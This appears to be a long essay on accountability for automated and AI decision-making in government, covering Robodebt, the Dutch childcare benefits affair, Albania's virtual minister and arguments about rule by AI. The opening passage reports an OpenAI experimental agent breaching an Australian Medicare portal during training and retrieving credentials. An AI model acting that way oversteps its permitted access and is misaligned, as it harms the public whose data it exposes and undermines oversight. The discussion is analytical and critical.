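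The delay in telling Australia is much simpler. At least four weeks after its security team recorded the incident, OpenAI emailed a public address at Services Australia that receives tips about security flaws. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said staff saw the matter as "a technical situation", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. This explains why they didn't contact ministers, but it is a weak excuse for waiting, because the agency could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI investigated. The delay involves no responsibility gap, because people at the company knew what had happened and could have told Australia sooner. If outsiders can't say which of them decided to wait, it is because they lack evidence that the company's own messages could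 presumably supply.

OpenAI chose the model, the task and the safeguards, so by Himmelreich's standard it controlled whether the breach occurred. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. Closer supervision was possible, then, at least by October. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say that the experimental model had a control gap, which seems right regardless of who, if anyone, was to blame.

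Services Australia had some control too, because it was running an outdated portal. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency owes the public a more secure system, but poor security doesn't give anyone permission to access it.

The collective answer works well here because OpenAI is an organised company. Each member of its staff might have an excuse if, for example, the people who set the research tasks assumed somebody else was watching the agents. The company could still have combined what its teams knew and decided to wait for better monitoring. Blaming "the AI industry" for the breach would be like blaming the supply network, because the industry has no procedure for approving one company's training runs.

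Kwon flew to Sydney and began his evidence on 6 October with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. Kwon could answer for the company even if he had no part in the breach, because a senior officer can speak for it and commit it to changes. He conceded that the company's response was "not good enough" and that it should have told the people affected much sooner.

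Good answers also have to be accurate. In its first email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. The minister received much the same account in a briefing on 18 September. By the end of the month, OpenAI's public statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, and apologised for the company's response as well as for the breach. The company may have learned more in between, but for a time the minister was relying on a mistaken account that her officials could not easily check.

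The company also had no clear legal duty to come forward. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Letting a company choose whether to answer is close to what Kiener proposes, and the weeks of silence show why such an arrangement needs a compulsory rule behind it.

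OpenAI paid for its own investigation. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026) reports that the company also promised to support the affected agencies and to fund government work with credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund. Australian taxpayers paid for the officials who spent September checking the portal and taking it offline. OpenAI's offer may eventually cover more than that cost, but the company made it voluntarily rather than as a penalty.

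When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes government plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

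The government also accepted 18 recommendations from its own review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. A suggested "failure to prevent" offence would apply to a company if an AI model it developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. As with corporate manslaughter in Britain, prosecutors would not have to find a guilty individual. A company that had taken every reasonable step would be innocent, as it should be if nobody was at fault. Anyone its model had harmed would then need a separate rule making the company pay even without fault.

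## Governments that handed decisions to automated systems

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which the public called Robodebt. It caused a much worse scandal than the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal of the same agency, which had since been renamed.

### Robodebt

The department proposed the scheme early in 2015. Social Services, a separate department in charge of benefits law, warned that the plan might need new legislation. LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, reports that on 20 February Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a paper that mentioned this possibility, and agreed that the proposal should go ahead. The version that reached the cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would average people's incomes. The cabinet approved the scheme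 for that year's budget.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If a student earned 26,000 dollars between July and December and nothing afterwards, the software would record 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year. If she received a benefit from January to June, it would wrongly flag her for unreported income in all 13 fortnights.

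The department then asked her to prove otherwise and billed her if she didn't. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says that the scheme reached back to 2010–11, so people could need payslips more than five years old. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year, one by one. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

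*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that the department raised 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The department pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors. The broadcaster SBS reports that some people went hungry and some died by suicide.

Newspapers were attacking the scheme by the end of 2016, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, and the department continued the practice without appealing his ruling. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt had no legal basis. After a change of government, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into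 the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he disputes. In a sealed chapter it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), Morrison and five officials, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily, *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals*, 2024). It later reversed that decision and interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses.

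The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, concludes that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people investigated did not. The NACC found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors because the key admissions they made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

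The government refunded or cancelled the debts. It also agreed in 2021 to pay 112 million dollars in a class action, and the victims' lawyers reopened that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars, an average of 3,800 dollars for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 to be paid. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government above 2.4 billion dollars. Taxpayers bear that cost, which is more than three times the sum the department had pursued people for.

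### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch parliament created the modern system of childcare benefits in 2005 and left the tax authority to run it. Parents receive the money in advance and account for it later. After a fraud scandal in 2013, ministers and members of parliament demanded tougher checks, and the tax authority began using a self-learning program to score applications for risk.

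An official checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that the official was not told why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality in this scoring was unlawful and discriminatory.

The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who couldn't document part of their own contribution to childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit, so a missing receipt for 300 euros might mean repaying 10,000. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected the childcare agency the families used. The figure of 20,000 families in early reports proved too low, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

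The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017. That year a lawyer inside the tax authority wrote a memo advising compensation, and her superiors set it aside. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking questions until parliament held an inquiry. Its report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed the tax authority, the ministers, parliament for the harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding it. The highest of those courts had changed its reading of the law only in October 2019.

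The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. This was an unusually complete acceptance of political responsibility, since it included ministers who had nothing to do with childcare. But the ministers gave up little by resigning, because an election was due two months later. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity. Victims became entitled to at least 30,000 euros each, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

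### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a program called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services website, which the state's information agency runs. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and putting it into operation. Parliament approved the cabinet while the opposition protested that a program can't constitutionally be a minister.

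Rama promised to move decisions on tenders to Diella gradually, until procurement was free of corruption. He gave few details of how it would judge bids or who would check it. By the end of 2025 no contract was publicly known to be Diella's own decision, so its standing was closer to a project in the prime minister's office than to a minister.

There is no count of people harmed by Diella, and nothing yet to repair. The first scandal close to it involved people at the information agency that runs it. In December 2025 the agency's director was under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated suspected bid-rigging there. The allegations are unproven, but they point to a weakness in the plan, because whoever controls the agency could influence Diella's decisions.

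The decree is right to do something important, which is to name a person who can explain the appointment and whom parliament can question and remove. But a company that loses a tender also needs someone who can tell it why its bid scored badly, and Rama can hardly know that.

### What the software did and what people did

| Source of failure | Robodebt | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No law allowed debts based on averaging alone | A small gap in the records could cost a family the whole benefit |
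| Policy | Claimants had to disprove the debt | Ministers put catching fraud ahead of fairness |
| Officials | Two misled colleagues or the Ombudsman | Managers ignored legal advice; staff stopped payments without giving reasons |
| Software | Applied a bad formula quickly and without checks | Scored people partly by nationality |

Robodebt's software worked as intended. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistakes, but not at a rate of 20,000 a week, and might have noticed that the student had no job in March. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

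In the Netherlands, the software unfairly influenced whom officials investigated. But switching it off would not have stopped investigators from picking out families by hand, and it would have left in place the law's all-or-nothing rule, which largely determined how much families lost.

### Imperfect delegation

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, doubt that opaque AI is the main obstacle to holding officials to account. Robodebt supports their view, since its method of dividing annual income by 26 was easy to understand. In their ideal case, a program does exactly what an official wants and she knows how relying on it affects her own judgment, so she remains fully responsible for what it does. Delegation is imperfect when it falls short of this ideal, and they describe three common ways this happens.

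Under "distributed responsibility", other people have shaped the official's decision to rely on the program. Loi and Spielkamp's example is a personnel officer who uses software to rate job applicants. Her managers gave her little training, set tight deadlines and encouraged her to use the software for every applicant. Under "induced acceptance", the official has no good alternative to a program that serves somebody else's goals. This could happen if a supplier designed a benefits program to recover as much money as possible and the agency had bought no other. Under "acceptance through ignorance", the official doesn't understand the program well enough to see that it is wrong for the case in front of her.

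The personnel officer can be honest and still fail to answer for her decision. If a rejected applicant asks the officer why she made it, she can truthfully say that the software's rating seemed the fairest method in the time she had. But that isn't a good reason, because the software was never suitable for that purpose. Punishing her wouldn't give the applicant a better reason. The applicant may also have no right to question the manager who set the deadlines or the company that wrote the software.

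Loi and Spielkamp conclude that everyone with a significant part in the decision must be held accountable. They don't excuse the officer altogether, because she still chooses to rely on the software. Their account fits Robodebt's front-line staff well, but it fits the officials who misled others less well, because those officials knew what they were doing.

### Ethics sinks

A government might avoid blame by treating its software as the decision-maker. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat something as a moral agent.

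They see two likely causes of the mistake. People may think that deleting or retraining a program punishes it, or they may respond to a human-like face and voice. Diella, which has both, appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress and addressed parliament by video in the first person.

Schmitz and Bryson deny that software could be a responsible member of a bureaucracy. A bureaucracy keeps order partly through promotion, demotion and the threat of dismissal, which work because people reliably care about them. Engineers can build a program that responds to penalties, but they or an intruder can just as easily remove that response. This is a good reason not to rely on punishing software, but it doesn't settle whether software could ever deserve blame.

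Their alternative is to think of AI as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an organisation. Like its forms and procedures, AI extends what officials can do without choosing the organisation's aims. They propose three rules:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
- Make sure that the people who use a system can verify that it is working correctly.
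- Use AI only where it harms neither the faithful carrying out of laws nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

The last rule is partly meant to protect differences of judgment among officials. Officials can follow the rule on verification without understanding how a neural network works internally. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, for example, an official can read both documents and check whether the marks are correct.

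A Dutch official who received a file with a high risk score could not check the score by reading the file, because it didn't show whether the parents were cheating. Verifying a prediction takes statistics on many cases, including a random sample of families whom the program did not flag. An agency that investigates only the flagged families cannot learn how many others would have looked just as suspicious under investigation.

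The rules are more useful than the diagnosis, because clear lines of accountability would have helped in the Robodebt case whatever anyone believed about machines. Hardly anyone thought the Robodebt software was morally guilty, so it was not an ethics sink by the strict definition. Responsibility was still lost between two departments, their lawyers and a cabinet that lacked the facts, which is the older problem of many hands. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence of what happened that it had to piece the story together from emails and briefing papers.

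Schmitz and Bryson have good reason to call an ethics sink the result of design decisions. People chose to buy a program that keeps no usable records, or to give it a minister's title, and they are answerable for the confusion that follows.

### A core of decisions that states may not delegate

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues that some decisions are unsuitable for software, however well it is designed and supervised. It calls these decisions the "non-delegable core" and requires an accountable human to take part in making them. The core includes decisions that affect fundamental rights, have irreversible consequences, use coercive power, or call for contextual moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance.

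The proposal is based on who can bear responsibility and be overruled or removed, and does not claim that people decide better. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom, but that kind of argument weakens as machines improve. According to the proposal, the danger will grow as software improves, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that is usually right.

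*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* answers three objections. The first is that people already make the decisions when they write the program's rules. The paper replies that the cases at issue are the ones that rules written in advance don't cover. The second is that another AI could check the system's decisions. The paper replies that this adds another machine but still no one who can answer for the decision. The third is that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. The paper accepts this, but says that these gains improve the decision without providing anyone to answer for it.

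The proposal's second level covers harms that no single decision reveals. An official looking at one Dutch family's file could not have seen that the program was picking out foreigners. A separate body would continuously monitor the whole pattern of decisions and have the power to correct it.

The criteria are broad. Taking back a benefit is coercive, and a family that loses one may lose its home, so most of what Robodebt did would fall inside the core. That would probably not have made the scheme unworkable. If an official had spent half an hour on each of 20,000 letters a week, the department would have needed about 270 full-time staff. Paying them would have been a real expense, but a small one compared with 2.4 billion dollars.

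Having a human being present when a decision is made guarantees little. Dutch officials handled the flagged files themselves, and judges upheld the decisions. Accountability also may not require a person at the moment of decision. If a state can itself be responsible, it might answer for an automated refusal through a minister who never saw the file. The case for having someone there is strongest where a decision needs moral judgment in context, because only a person who sees the file in time can notice what the rule has missed. For routine coercion, such as a fixed parking fine, a quick appeal to a human being seems good enough.

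### What the law requires now

No general law creates such a core. The nearest thing in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A parliament can therefore fully automate benefit decisions if it passes a law that authorises this and protects claimants.

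Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators say that token human involvement does not take a decision outside the article, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The Dutch risk score might still fall outside the article, since officials used it to choose whom to investigate and then decided about the money themselves.

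The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the human oversight of automated systems. With narrow exceptions, it classifies an AI system as high-risk if a public body uses it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. Article 26 requires the public body to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

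These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. They may also not cover some of the worst cases. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR would have applied to a similar scheme in Europe.

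The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many members outside the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. States that ratify it must provide oversight, accountability for harm to human rights, and effective remedies, but they largely choose how. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to take effect.

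Australia has so far relied mainly on promises. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. The government accepted the framework and the audit body, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Terry Carney, who had ruled against averaging, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural causes of such schemes.

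### The official who signs

All these rules give an agency an incentive to put a human name at the bottom of every letter. An official who signs 400 letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to compare a year of payslips with the department's figures.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, this person takes the blame, which protects the technology and those who chose it. According to Schmitz and Bryson, someone in a crumple zone has something to lose but no room to decide, while a properly accountable official has both.

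Officials who sign letters produced by a machine are also worse off than civil servants traditionally have been. Civil servants accept limits on their discretion, and in return they carry little blame for following the rules. The officials who sign the machine's letters give up that discretion but aren't protected from blame.

An official who signs a decision is answerable for it if she can see the evidence behind it, has time to read that evidence, can refuse to sign without harming her career, and can stop the letter by refusing. If any of these conditions is missing, the claimant's questions should go to whoever withheld it, usually a manager or a minister. The official may still deserve some blame. If she signs a form that says "I have reviewed this case" when she knows she hasn't, she is telling the claimant something false, though pressure from above may partly excuse her.

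Ben Green, whose 2021 paper criticised rules on human oversight, would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them, before adopting it. A simple way to collect that evidence is to slip files with known errors into the pile and count how many the officials catch. If they approve nearly all of them, the review is not working, and managers who keep the system running after that are to blame for the errors that get through.

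## Objections to rule by a machine that decides better than people

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are easy to condemn because the decisions were bad. A machine that reliably decided better than any minister, parliament or electorate would be harder to condemn. It would detect that a student had no job in March, and it would also write disability law, set taxes and decide whether to go to war.

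Epistocracy is rule by whoever is more likely to decide correctly. AI epistocracy is rule by an artificial system that is more likely to do so than any person or group. Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI epistocracy. He still rejects AI epistocracy because it would give a people too little opportunity for moral achievement. No existing system is this reliable across all of politics, but assuming that one is helps separate objections to a machine's mistakes from objections to its rule.

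### Proposals for machines in politics

Most real proposals are more modest. In 2018 a chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, also meant to seek political office. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman grants that such candidates don't get tired and are hard to bribe, but he doubts that a chatbot could negotiate compromises or manage staff without human supervision.

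The physicist César Hidalgo would let each citizen train a personal bot on her views, and the bots would negotiate laws. Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" that infers people's preferences from their travel, purchases and online searches. Lechterman objects that people's online behaviour may reveal their vices more than their values, and that some people really do want to dominate others. Both schemes also neglect public debate, which helps people notice when their preferences are prejudiced or mistaken.

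Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything anyone has digitised. It knows what citizens want but uses its own judgment about justice and the common good to decide when their wishes should count. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept a moral obligation to hand power to a reliable algocrat.

In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which Lechterman cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed. It is also weak evidence that people would accept rule by a machine. Human members of a parliament could still outvote AI that held a fifth of the seats, and some respondents may only have wanted to express dissatisfaction with politicians.

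### Brennan's case for epistocracy

The best-known modern argument for epistocracy starts from juries. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, one relies on conspiracy theories, and one convicts a man for being a Muslim. He thinks the state may not enforce any of these verdicts, even if one happens to be correct. Telling the defendant that most juries do better would not justify enforcing the verdict.

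Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. Elections have such effects, and each voter helps to impose them on everyone else. Brennan cites evidence that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics and punish governments for bad weather. They have little incentive to do better, because a single vote almost never changes the result.

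Brennan would therefore let people vote only if they passed an exam on basic social science and the candidates. Reasonable people would disagree about what the exam should test, and he accepts for the sake of argument that this makes it unjust. But he considers it about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which excludes some capable seventeen-year-olds, and less unjust than enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He admits that a governing party might rig the exam, so he suggests trying it first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

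A ruling machine would avoid some of the problems with this scheme. One is the demographic objection David Estlund raised in *Democratic Authority*, that the people who pass the exam may share hidden biases that outweigh their extra knowledge. If most of them are well-off graduates, for example, they may know a lot about public finance but little about living on a disability benefit. Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that the objection doesn't apply to some forms of epistocracy and relies on questionable empirical assumptions against others. A machine gives no social class extra votes. Its training material may still overrepresent the educated, but if it decides better than people do, it must have corrected for this well enough.

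Self-interest is also less of a problem, since the machine owns no house and has no political office to protect. There is no exam to rig, although someone might tamper with the machine.

Brennan's competence principle isn't enough to justify AI epistocracy. A patient has a right to a competent surgeon, but not to the best one. Likewise, if an electorate is competent enough, nobody can complain under the principle merely because a machine would do better. A defender of machine rule has to show either that human electorates fall below the acceptable standard or that people have a right to the best available government, a much bolder claim.

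### Why knowing better isn't enough

A nutritionist may know what her client should eat, but she has no right to make him eat it. Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives anyone authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan avoids the fallacy by arguing only that incompetence disqualifies people from power. Estlund's objection applies to machines too, because it doesn't depend on the expert being human.

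Still, it shows only that superior knowledge does not justify political power by itself, and Estlund has also considered what further conditions might justify it. His *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) compares epistocracy with interfering in someone's life to prevent her mistakes. We usually may not do this to an adult, but we may do it to a small child, because the child is not competent and we can prevent serious harm. Estlund asks why a large enough gap in competence couldn't justify unequal political power as well. Most democracies already deny children the vote for roughly this reason. The case for interference also seems stronger in politics, because voting badly helps to harm others, whereas personal mistakes such as eating badly mostly harm the person who makes them.

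The gap in competence between the machine and an adult might be wider than the gap between an adult and a child. But Estlund doubts that the size of the gap is all that matters, since we are not entitled to take over a competent person's decisions just because we are more competent. This seems right where democracy works tolerably well. But if voters were about to choose a policy that would cause a famine, and the machine could prevent it, it would be much harder to insist on their right to decide. Estlund thinks defenders of democracy owe an answer to such cases, though he doesn't think the cases defeat democracy.

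Estlund's other main objection is that any basis for distributing political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, roughly those of reasonable people. Rule by a machine avoids disagreement about which citizens are competent, but people would still have to agree that the machine is competent. Brennan remarks that no reasonable person could object to an exam if there were indisputable evidence that it worked, and the same is true of a machine. Such evidence may be available for forecasting floods or detecting overpayments, where we can compare the machine's answers with what happened. It is hard to imagine for abortion law, because people would judge the machine's record by the moral views on which they disagree. The objection therefore still applies where moral disagreement is deep, even if the machine decides correctly, because nobody could prove to everyone else that it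 does.

### Inferiors and masters

Some philosophers value democracy because unequal power makes some people the social inferiors of others. This concern is a serious objection to Brennan's exam, since a citizen who failed it would have to obey laws made by neighbours who had passed. Lechterman doubts that the objection works against an algocrat, which would not live among us or expect privileges, and under which citizens would be equally powerless.

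Estlund makes the idea more exact by suggesting that people may have a right to "symmetrical subjection", which means that no one has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. Democracy leaves people subject to others but makes the subjection mutual. If the machine is not a person and no human controls it, AI epistocracy also meets this condition, because no person has legal power over any other.

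Somebody may well control the machine. On Pettit's definition, which Estlund quotes, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without the other controlling that power. If a company can retrain the machine, the company's directors dominate everyone, even if they never retrain it. Albania's virtual minister has this weakness on a small scale, since a government agency runs it.

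If citizens could change or dismiss the machine by vote, no company would dominate them, but the machine would rule only as long as voters let it, and their ignorance and prejudice would again affect government. If nobody could change it, no human being would dominate anyone, but everyone would live under a power that no one controlled. Whether this counts as domination depends on whether the machine is an agent, and a machine that acts on its own view of justice looks more like an agent than current software does. Making it impossible to change would also be reckless, because people could not correct it if it began to make mistakes.

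The worry about social inferiority largely fails against an ideal machine, but the worry about domination remains and grows more serious as the machine gains power. The only way to address it is to leave the public in control, which gives up some of the supposed advantage of machine rule.

### Decisions the public can't follow

In 2016 John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in and understand public decisions. He thought algocracy threatened the legitimacy of those decisions even if it improved them. Like Estlund, he held that good results don't justify power that people have no chance to understand or contest.

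In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022), Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari apply the point to agencies and courts. They argue that accuracy and efficiency are not enough for democratic legitimacy. In their view, officials should act for reasons that serve the legislature's aims, and the public should have access to those reasons. Machine learning makes this difficult because its results come from statistical operations that are often opaque.

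Beckman (2023), in *AI Ethics*, finds machine learning in tension with two common accounts of what makes public power legitimate. One requires officials to carry out the will of the people, and the other requires reasons that the public can accept. A program might learn that benefit claimants who phone late at night are more likely to have made a false claim. That could be true and useful, but no legislature chose it as a ground for cutting off a benefit, and a claimant who works shifts could reasonably reject it.

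Human decision-makers hide their reasons too. A judge who dislikes a defendant can write a respectable judgment that never mentions the dislike. But the published reasons matter, because an appeal court can test whether they support the result and later judges have to take them into account. The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, according to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*. A judge's written reasons make such a challenge possible, even if they don't fully explain her decision.

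If the ruling machine could give accurate reasons that people could check, this objection would be much weaker. But the machine may decide better because it weighs more considerations than people can follow. Chess players already accept computer moves they can't fully explain, but they are free to ignore them. A government that used only decisions it could explain might have to accept somewhat worse ones. That seems worthwhile for rules that send people to prison or take away their income, but less obviously so for the timing of traffic lights.

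### Acting in the people's name

Several philosophers oppose privatising some public work, such as running prisons, even if contractors would do it well. Chiara Cordelli argues in *The Privatized State* (2020) that a contractor always has to fill gaps in its instructions with its own judgment. It then decides other people's rights, she argues, as a private party with no authority to act in everyone's name. Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that public officials can speak for the public because they work within a practice that politicians continually guide.

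In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) extend the argument to machines. They claim that AI algorithms' decisions can't count as public decisions, meaning ones made in the public's name, and that this affects whether governments may replace officials with algorithms.

Dorfman and Harel's argument seems too strong for software with a narrow task. If parliament fixes a pension formula and a program applies it, the pension decision is as public as one a clerk makes with a calculator. The program also lacks the profit motive that makes people distrust contractors. The argument is more convincing where the software has to settle what the law leaves open. If the law promises support to anyone with a "serious" disability and leaves the machine to decide what that means, no official has made that judgment for the public. A machine that ruled outright would take no direction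 from politicians, so on their view nothing would connect its decisions with the public.

Even if a machine's decisions are good, it matters who makes them. When the Dutch state apologises to the families it wrongly accused, the apology is worth something because it comes from the political community that wronged them. A ruling machine could calculate that an apology was due and write a better one, but it would not be the Dutch people's apology. Citizens who had to pay for the machine's mistakes could also ask what made those mistakes theirs. They would share political responsibility for setting up and keeping the machine, but they could no longer say they had made the policy.

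### Authorisation

Perhaps the people could make the machine's decisions their own by approving them. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater 2025) starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with "lottocracy", in which randomly chosen assemblies of about 300 people would each legislate on a single subject, such as farming or taxes. Guerrero argues that these assemblies would be harder for wealthy interests to capture and would produce laws that are better and closer to what the public wants.

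Slater points out that if those were the only things that mattered, a good enough machine would be better still. He imagines one called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. Politicians adopt more and more of its proposals. When a politician goes against its advice and things go badly, angry citizens vote to let Landru make all policy automatically.

Slater objects that rule by a machine lacks authorisation. An assistant who orders new office furniture without asking has wronged her employer, even if he would have ordered the same furniture. If he had told her to decide such things herself, she would not have wronged him, but the choice still wouldn't be his. Slater thinks a society likewise loses autonomy when it stops making its own important decisions, because autonomy involves being responsible for the shape of one's life.

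He thinks a single referendum can't fix this, because autonomy has to last. He also doubts that people can authorise a policy if they know nothing about its content or the reasons for it. Landru would therefore have to explain why it selects a policy over the alternatives. Not every voter would need to understand the explanation, as long as some people could understand it and explain it to the rest.

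Two points weaken the argument. Voters today approve party programmes they haven't read, so a strict requirement of understanding would also count against existing democracies. Estlund also stresses that collective self-government doesn't make each individual self-governing. A citizen who votes against Landru's tax plan and loses is subject to other people's will, even if the society as a whole is autonomous.

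The argument still shows what the people as a body would lose by transferring power. Citizens who regularly vote on proposals that have been explained to them can later say that the resulting policy was theirs, unlike a citizen whose grandparents voted once for Landru. Slater doesn't object to a machine that drafts laws for the public to accept or reject, an arrangement that keeps much of the machine's expertise while the people still rule.

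Lechterman considers a related defence of democracy, that people would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making. He is unsure how much this matters, and suspects that many people would accept some alienation in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice. The same trade-off arises for autonomy. Human rule would be easy to defend if it led only to slightly worse tax policy, but harder if it led to thousands of avoidable deaths a year. Those who died would have lost far more than a say in government, and many of them might have been children who had no vote.

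### A person who bears the weight

A judge who sends someone to prison for life ought to feel the seriousness of what she is doing. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that people subject to such decisions are owed this seriousness, even if a machine would reach the same verdict. The argument relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are due simply as human moral agents. On this view, someone must understand what the decision means for the particular person's life, endorse it and take responsibility for it, rather than just read out a machine's result.

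Susienka thinks handing over such decisions also diminishes the people who used to make them. Judges and doctors would lose the habit of judgment, and citizens might stop feeling responsible for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may begin to doubt the law behind it. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

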